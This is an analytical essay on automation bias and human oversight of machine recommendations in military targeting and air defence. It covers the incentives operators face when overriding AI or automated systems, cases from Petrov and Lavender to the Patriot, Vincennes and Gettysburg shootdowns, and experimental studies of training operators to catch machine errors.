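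When the advice was nonstandard, however, participants in all three of Tacconelli and colleagues' samples rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. This suggests that an operator is safer overriding the machine when a recognised procedure supports the override. For example, a battery could have a written rule that crews hold fire when the tower reports a friendly aircraft on that bearing. An officer who followed the rule would override the software while following accepted practice.

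These participants were judging a stranger's lawsuit online, and most of them had no professional knowledge of the decision. The 248 German physicians are the nearest equivalent to officers on a board of inquiry, because they were judging a member of their own profession. They also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it. But no version described a doctor who saved the patient by rejecting the advice, so the ratings don't measure the credit a justified override earns.

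An armed force could run the same experiment on its own officers. Those who write appraisals or sit on inquiries would each read one of two accounts of an incident. Both accounts would describe the same harm and the same available evidence, but the operator would follow the machine in one and reject it in the other. The difference in the punishment the officers recommend would estimate the gap between r and f in that force. A second pair of accounts, in which the decision turned out well, would show whether correct overrides earn any credit.

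### What happened to Stanislav Petrov

Stanislav Petrov made the best-known justified override in military history, and it earned him little at the time. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 when its computers reported American missile launches, and he correctly judged the alarm to be false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes him as the kind of person people have in mind when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions.

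In interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, Petrov said that a senior general first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log during the alarm. He received no reward. He said this was because honouring him would have meant blaming the influential people responsible for the faulty system. He moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, although he denied that the army had forced him out. Foreign organisations gave him awards decades later. Much of this account relies on his own memory, and it does not establish that the override ended his career.

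His explanation does identify a loss that the simple formula leaves out. A correct override can embarrass whoever bought, built or vouched for the machine. If the duty officer loses 1 for a correct override, the officer's personal threshold rises from 75% to about 86%, because overriding now brings a loss whether or not the machine was wrong.

No published study has tracked the careers of military operators after they overrode a machine. An armed force could do this by comparing the promotions and postings of operators who overrode a system with those of operators who had similar records but did not. Until one does, estimates of r for any service are guesses based on models, mock trials and a few famous stories.

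### Lavender and the demand for targets

Wartime testimony describes time pressure and quotas more clearly than blame. Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, described how Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. According to Keating's summary of the reporting, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong in up to 10% of cases.

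At 20 seconds each, 100 approvals take about 33 minutes, and up to ten of them would be wrong. An officer who wanted to spend 15 minutes on each name would need 25 hours for the same list. The officers also said their superiors kept demanding more targets and shouted when too few arrived. By their account, the army had authorised the use of Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine the raw data behind each name. An officer who stopped to examine it would have delivered fewer targets than superiors wanted, for the sake of a check that nobody required.

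The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later that month the Guardian reported on a 2023 video in which an officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find militants in Gaza. The video is hard to reconcile with the military's general denial, but it does not confirm the 20-second approvals or the pressure for targets, which rest on anonymous testimony.

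If the testimony is accurate, an officer trained to doubt Lavender would have gone back to the same queue and the same superiors.

### The pace of American targeting in Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, helped American forces generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran. It ran Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer publicly confirmed that Maven was used in strike missions, according to a Fudan University commentary citing Breaking Defense. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Keating, citing Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

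A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared part of the list before the war. If each target needed half an hour of human review, the whole list would take 500 working hours, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. An evaluator needs to know how many reviewers there were and how long each spent. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

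Faster list-making can make an override worse for the operator who makes it, even if the rules stay the same. Spending 20 minutes checking a doubtful entry is barely noticeable when a list takes six hours to prepare. If the list takes only ten minutes, the check triples the time, and everyone waiting can see who caused the delay.

Speed also makes some objections harder to defend than others. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a local community against the coalition, and no fixed rule settles whether to go ahead. An operator who vetoes a strike on a hospital can point to the law, but one who vetoes a strike because it seems unwise can offer only a judgment, which a commander in a hurry can easily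 dismiss.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report described its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to CNN's reporting, as relayed by Schuler, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

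According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, could not establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

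Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible because the later check showed that the underlying intelligence did not support the report. It is less certain whether the analyst deferred to the chatbot against evidence already at hand, which matters under the stricter definition used by Jovchevski and colleagues.

The people who received the report faced a different problem, because it looked like ordinary intelligence and they saw no machine recommendation to override. Questioning it meant questioning a colleague's finished work on an urgent nuclear matter. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing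 less of the source. If a label showed which findings came from a chatbot, readers would at least know which ones to question.

The officials who halted the boarding also show that people sometimes stop a machine's mistake late and under pressure. They had strong reasons to look again, because wrongly boarding a Chinese ship could have started a war. Few entries on a list of 1,000 targets get that kind of attention. Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times reports whether anyone received credit for catching the mistake, or what happened to the analyst.

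### Why Minab is a separate question

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

The reported explanations involve different failures. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. They also said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their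 team's role.

Only the second of these claims, about excessive confidence, describes something like automation bias. The approver could have checked the recommendation if recent imagery of a school was one click away and there was time to open it, but not if the screen showed only the same outdated label that Maven had used. The missing specialists are a separate problem, because their job was to raise objections that a busy operator might not. According to Keating, Palantir responded by having the system review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, which addresses the outdated data but not an approver's excessive confidence.

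The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Minab school strike in March and interviewed service members involved (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. His belief does not settle whether that person could have known better. Training courses should not present Minab to operators as a proven case of automation bias.

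### Pressures towards overriding

Operators also have strong reasons not to follow a machine's mistake, most obviously the fear of killing a friendly pilot or a family. Suppose the duty officer cares about the mission's losses as well as personal ones. On the same scale, the mission's R is 1 and its F is 9, while the officer's own are 6 and 2. Adding the two sets of losses gives a threshold of 7/18, or 39%. If the officer gives the mission's losses five times that weight, the threshold falls to 19%. Conscience brings the officer's threshold much closer to the mission's, but the career penalty still keeps it too high.

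Fear can also make an officer more likely to accept the machine's warning. An officer who wrongly rejects a missile warning may be standing on the airfield when the missile arrives. Concern for friends is then a reason both to spare the jet and to protect the crew.

The other pressure is legal. Software cannot stand trial, so the blame people want to place on it has to fall on someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested who receives it in an experiment with 199 American mock jurors. A third of them initially assigned some fault to an AI system. The participants then learned that the system could not legally bear any fault and had to divide it again. The AI's share often moved to its user and to the victim. An operator who expects to share the blame with the software may be underestimating how much of it will fall on them.

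Doctors seem to expect trouble whether they follow the machine or override it. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist expected the doctor to be blamed if a patient died after the doctor trusted the machine. Participants also worried about the legal risk of acting against its recommendations. Someone who sees risk in both choices may pass the decision to a superior, which takes time and leaves it to a person who knows less about the case.

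The economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) shows how liability can make people check AI advice. In the model, an operator uses the advice to decide whether to take a risky action, and can pay for a check that sometimes reveals that the advice is unreliable. Suppose the action brings the operator a benefit of 1, but has a 30% chance of doing 20 of harm to other people and 2 of damage to the operator's reputation. An operator who has to pay for the harm will stop on discovering that the advice is unreliable, because going ahead would bring an expected loss of 5.6. If the developer pays instead, going ahead still brings the operator an expected gain of 0.4, so the operator would ignore the result of the check and has no reason to pay for it.

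Even the liable operator gains little from checking good software. If favourable advice is unreliable 10% of the time and a check detects this half the time, the check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 5.6, or 0.28. If the unreliable share falls to 2%, the check is worth only about 0.06, and an operator whose check costs 0.1 stops checking. De Chiara and colleagues find that better technology can end supervision in this way even where supervision is still desirable. They also find that making operators liable is worthwhile only if it leads them to check.

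Unlike the operators in this model, soldiers seldom pay compensation for the harm they cause. They instead face discipline, prosecution or the end of a career, and only if someone investigates. Where investigations of mistaken strikes are rare or take years, legal liability adds little to f when a soldier decides whether to override the machine. But a superior waiting for the next target can make the soldier feel the consequences of a veto immediately.

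## What Patriot and Aegis crews were trained to do

For decades, the US Army has operated Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, and the US Navy has operated Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. Both are air-defence systems that can classify aircraft, pick targets and fire without a person's approval. A 2024 CSET study found that the two systems work in much the same way but that the services organised their crews differently, with the Army favouring the machine's decisions and the Navy favouring the sailors'. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

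### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a nearby Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery.

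The crew got no answer when they queried the aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft answers a radio signal with a code. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the men on board did not know about. The battery could send encrypted queries but did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew could not easily consult anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing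 both men in the Tornado.

Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training together made up only one of the eight contributory factors the board listed. Another was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had based it on missiles from around the world instead of the known threat in Iraq, so a jet on an ordinary descent could match it. The crew's training likewise covered generic threats but not the specific Iraqi ones or how to spot a false alarm. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

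Under the strict definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, this may not have been automation bias. The crew did check the software's classification, and the missing IFF reply supported it. But they had no reason to wait, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. Better training might have given them a reason by teaching them which missiles Iraq was likely to fire and how a friendly jet with a dead transponder would look on the screen.

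### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

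On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

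The agreement between the two reports was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both came from Patriot batteries rather than from different kinds of sensor. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar and says there was no ballistic missile.

According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on one of the jets, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

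The Washington Post describes the command centre as ordering the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation report, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". This is closer to Hawley's version. If Hawley is right, the director never knowingly approved an engagement, and a general lesson in scepticism would have helped less than knowing what "ready" did in that mode. The published accounts do not give the amount of time the director had.

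Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the system a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. But the two wrong engagements were 18% of the total, well above the 10% override threshold in the airfield example. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. None of the nine successes involved an anti-radiation missile, so they gave crews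 little reason to trust Patriot when it labeled the Tornado as one.

### What Hawley found in the Army's training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had drafted a paper warning about Patriot's automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) later published the paper as *The Human Side of Automation*.

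Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, where misclassification is much more likely. Under early guidance, crews were not to use the mode. After Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that the Army afterwards reduced both the experience level of its crews and their training.

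The training that remained consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Instructors judged crews by whether they carried out procedures correctly, and the main aim was to certify them for the duty rota. In a drill with 200 tracks, all correctly labelled by the software, a trainee would make no mistakes whether they checked every label or none, but would finish sooner by checking none. If instructors score speed and correct procedure, such a drill rewards trainees for not checking labels, which is dangerous when a label is wrong.

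The Army's routine personnel moves also took operators out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient, so even a good course would have had to start again with each new crew.

Hawley set three conditions for using such a system prudently. Crews must accept that it can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it and when to scrutinize it. They also need long, hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch their judgment. Developers must be able to change the design after watching people use it, instead of leaving most testing until the design is nearly fixed.

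The Army accepted the first condition, at least in principle. It acknowledged that Patriot is not always right and added oversight of engagement decisions. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system to test its classifications. Hawley did not think this was enough. In 2017 he wrote that courses were not substantially longer, most changes were additions to old curricula, and crews still moved on too soon. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

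After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This restriction, rather than any training measure, did most to prevent another shootdown. It protected friendly aircraft, but there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat, and that only luck limited the harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

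Hawley's account is credible because he predicted the problem and then investigated it for the Army. But he observed one force and had no comparison group of crews trained differently, so he could not measure how many errors better training would prevent. He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, since people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds. In an undated paper on training for this kind of supervision, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues write that the subject "remains largely unaddressed" in air and missile defence.

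Other investigators put more of the blame on the equipment. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy, that identification systems performed poorly, and that data from different sensors were not combined. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes case to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. These explanations are compatible with Hawley's, whose third condition concerns development, but they suggest that training alone would have left much of the danger in place.

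### How the Navy's practice differed

With both Aegis and Patriot, operators can identify each track themselves, have the software identify it, or allow the software to fire unless someone stops it. The table shows how the two services' practices differed. Its first three rows draw on CSET's comparison, and the last draws on the incident records.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Sailors can identify tracks by hand even in an autonomous mode |
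| Staffing and training | Rote drills, with an emphasis on speed and trust | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work on one track, and training warns that equipment fails |
| Responsibility | Crews came to trust the system "without question" | Manuals put the burden on the people on watch |
| Decision to fire | The battery crew, or a director at battalion level | The ship's captain, advised by a team in the same room |

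Aegis operators control much of the automation through doctrine, the Navy's term for rules that the crew switches on for particular tasks. One rule sends IFF queries to aircraft in a chosen area, another assigns identities, a third removes false tracks such as weather, and a fourth allows the ship to fire automatically at threats that meet set conditions. Crews can therefore automate the queries and still make the judgments themselves. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot was that its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Some of the difference that CSET attributes to organisation may therefore come from design.

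CSET names certification as one way that organisations shape reliance on machines, but does not compare the standards the Army and Navy required. Hawley describes Army courses as geared to getting crews onto the rota, which suggests that a certificate was weak evidence of judgment. An evaluator would want to know whether either service failed candidates for accepting a wrong classification from the system.

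The Navy's scepticism about equipment did not always lead to caution. A 1991 training manual that CSET quotes warned that IFF might malfunction and told crews to send aircraft to look at a doubtful contact. But the manual also said that if time was short and the contact did not give the right reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following that advice could have fired on the Tornado too.

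### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship on its way to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

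The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. In the combat information centre, where the crew tracked and fought targets, sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty thought this operator had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft at the airport, because his equipment was still querying that location. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat.

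The inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly, and suggested that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. They had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before, killing 37 sailors. The display also made errors easier, because the large screens did not show altitude and operators had to read changing figures on a small one.

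The crew's mistake had the same effect as overriding correct advice, and it killed far more people than the two Patriot errors combined. Strictly speaking, the crew did not override Aegis, because it had not recommended holding fire. This was not algorithm aversion either, since nobody decided that the computer was unreliable and the crew believed they were reporting what it showed.

A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence against the aircraft needed to be. Suppose a captain counts only lives, expects an attack to kill as many people as the one on the Stark did, and knows that the contact is either an attacker or a full airliner. Holding fire on an attacker would cause 37 deaths, and firing on an airliner would cause 290. Firing would therefore reduce expected deaths only if the probability that the contact was an attacker exceeded 290/(290 + 37), or 89%. A captain who thought the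 aircraft might be a fighter with no intention of attacking would reach a lower figure.

A Navy bonus for every departure from the machine's data would have encouraged the kind of error made on the Vincennes, while a bonus for agreeing with the machine would have encouraged the Patriot crews to fire. In all three cases, someone needed to test the leading explanation against separate evidence. On the Vincennes, that meant reading the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, and saying aloud whether it had gone up or down. The Navy could reward a sailor for doing this whether or not the sailor ended up agreeing with Aegis.

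The Navy did not punish Rogers. The inquiry led to a recommendation to censure the officer who had coordinated the ship's air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his period in command. The air-defence coordinator received a commendation medal, with a citation that praised him for completing the firing procedure quickly and precisely. Leniency towards people who make honest mistakes under fire is defensible, but the citation rewarded speed, as the Army's drills did, and other officers could see that it had helped earn a medal.

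The disaster also led the Navy to start a research programme in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers studied how teams in combat information centres deal with ambiguous tracks. They designed displays that set out the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, and taught teams to review how well they had shared information, communicated, backed each other up and led during exercises. The programme also included critical-thinking training for naval officers. The emphasis on teams suited the problem, because on the Vincennes the correct altitude was available in the room but the captain was hearing the wrong one.

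### The USS Gettysburg, 36 years later

In December 2024, the month after CSET published its comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after night strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

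This time the ship's information was poor. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had been breaking down for weeks. The people on watch did not know IFF was down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". As with the Tornado, a missing electronic reply made a friendly aircraft look hostile.

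The investigators nevertheless judged the captain's decision wrong, given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. Several qualified people were involved, but none challenged the decision effectively. U.S. Fleet Forces Command cited a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, and the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

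Lack of practice together was part of the reason. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One official in the group complained that their joint exercise had been too short to try something, see it fail and try again. The complaint resembles Hawley's criticism of Patriot training, although it comes from the Navy, which CSET held up as a contrast to the Army.

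The Navy removed the captain the next month. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. It says it took action against others involved but has not published the details. Sailors elsewhere therefore cannot learn from the report whether the Navy faulted anyone for staying silent.

### What the comparison can support

The evidence that training shaped the Patriot crews' behaviour is fairly strong. The RAF's board, the Army's own board and Hawley all criticised the training, and the Tornado crew fired in the way it prescribed. There is much less evidence that the Navy's approach produces better decisions. Both services' records consist mainly of disasters, and nobody has published a count of the times an Aegis or Patriot crew correctly questioned the machine. Without that count, neither a catch rate nor a false rejection rate can be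 calculated for either service.

The missions also differ too much for accident counts to settle the matter. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time for discussion, while the crew of the Vincennes had several minutes. A cruiser has its captain and a large team on board, but the battery that shot down the Tornado was operating almost alone. A habit of asking for a second opinion could therefore work well on the ship and be useless to the battery.

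An armed force could test the effect of training more directly by randomly assigning crews to two courses, one built on standard drills and the other on doubtful tracks. Both groups would face the same simulated raid, with the same equipment and time limits. Some friendly jets would be mislabelled as missiles, as the Tornado was, and some missiles as friendly. The raid should also include correctly labelled airliners flying towards the crew during an attack, so that the test measures how often crews reject correct labels as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

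## Training operators to catch machine errors

A course for operators can explain how AI works, warn about automation bias, have trainees practise with a machine that fails, drill a method for questioning first impressions, or teach people to accept a machine that outperforms them. Researchers have tried all five approaches, mostly on students. Warnings and practice with failures each reduced some errors, but trainees who made fewer errors of one kind often made no fewer of another.

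### Teaching people how AI works

Under the Political Declaration, states should teach personnel what military AI can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined whether people who know more about AI respond differently to its advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, practised five times with feedback, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

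The researchers scored each person's AI background from quiz questions, exposure to AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate it, and people who know a lot to recognise its limits. The results followed this pattern. The predicted chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest level of AI background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest level.

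If teaching moves people along this curve, a one-hour introduction to AI could make operators more deferential. The survey can't confirm this, because it compared people who already differed in AI background and didn't teach anyone about AI. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions completely correctly.

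The advice was right in a random half of cases, so some participants who changed their answers were correcting a mistake rather than making one. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is more encouraging for AI education than the curve itself, because it suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad.

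Participants with above-average trust in AI followed an algorithm substantially more often when the researchers described it as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. The description made less difference to participants with lower trust, so a briefing on a system's test results may have little effect on the crew members who distrust it most.

### What the West Point study can show

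In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. On the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background.

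Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that training works. But the study compared cadets with civilians instead of assigning people to training or no training. West Point selects its students, and they differed from the civilians in many other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, 43% of them were men compared with 72% of the cadets, and they had answered in 2022, before chatbots became commonplace. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap between the groups' answers does not matter much because the aircraft task stayed the same, but the public's experience of AI changed during that time.

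The study's regression gives little support to the idea that lessons about AI caused the gap between cadets and civilians. The cadets had much more AI background, but it did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the regression controlled for attending West Point. The regression might have missed a real effect, because it assumed a straight-line relationship and Horowitz and Kahn had found a curved one. Other explanations are at least as plausible, including general military training, selection, and cadets taking a military task more seriously. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the gap. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

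The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. But in the regression, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so skill at the task may not explain the gap either.

The design also favoured people who were reluctant to change their minds. The advice was right only half the time, however the researchers described it, so anyone who could identify aircraft did best by ignoring it. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials and civilians in 11.6%. Reluctance to change answers would therefore have reduced the cadets' commission errors even if they had no particular skill at spotting bad advice. But reluctance alone does not seem to explain the cadets' behaviour, because they switched more often when the adviser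 had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%), while civilians barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. The arithmetic suggests that these rates are poor evidence that cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. The study counted aversion whenever someone received correct advice and did not change their answer, which seems to include people who had already given that answer. A cadet who chose "friendly", saw the advice "friendly" and kept the answer would then count as averse.

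The number of trials supports this reading. Each cadet classified five easier aircraft, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The reported percentages cover 516 trials, about twice as many as if the study had counted only disagreements. The table estimates how many people actually refused correct advice, assuming that half the advice was correct and that participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice.

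| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with right advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Answer unchanged after right advice, reported as aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Already agreed with the advice (estimate) | 199 | 414 |
| Refused right advice (estimate) | 30 | 304 |
| False rejection rate (estimate) | 12% | 38% |

These estimates are rough, because practice had no time limit and the test did. But they show that the reported tie could hide a large advantage for the cadets. The researchers could settle this by publishing results for only the trials in which the first answer and the advice disagreed. This would also improve the figures on wrong advice. A participant who independently made the AI's mistake and stuck to it appears to count as having correctly rejected the advice.

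Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They call for similar tests with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers. Their study is evidence that one group of future officers deferred less to a poor adviser, but it does not estimate how a course would affect a serving crew.

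### Warnings and orders to verify

Telling people that a machine can fail does not make them check it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simplified flying tasks. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

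The aid failed to announce an event on six occasions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Overall, students with the aid still performed better, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

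These students underestimated the machine, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Correcting this belief would have given them more reason to trust the machine, so a course that only teaches accurate reliability figures may not reduce automation bias.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether different instructions would help. In their experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the same simulation. One group was told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and a second that they had to. A third group received the same order as the second, along with an explanation of automation bias, the two errors it causes and how to avoid them.

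| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and this is how people come to rely too much on aids | 2.59 |

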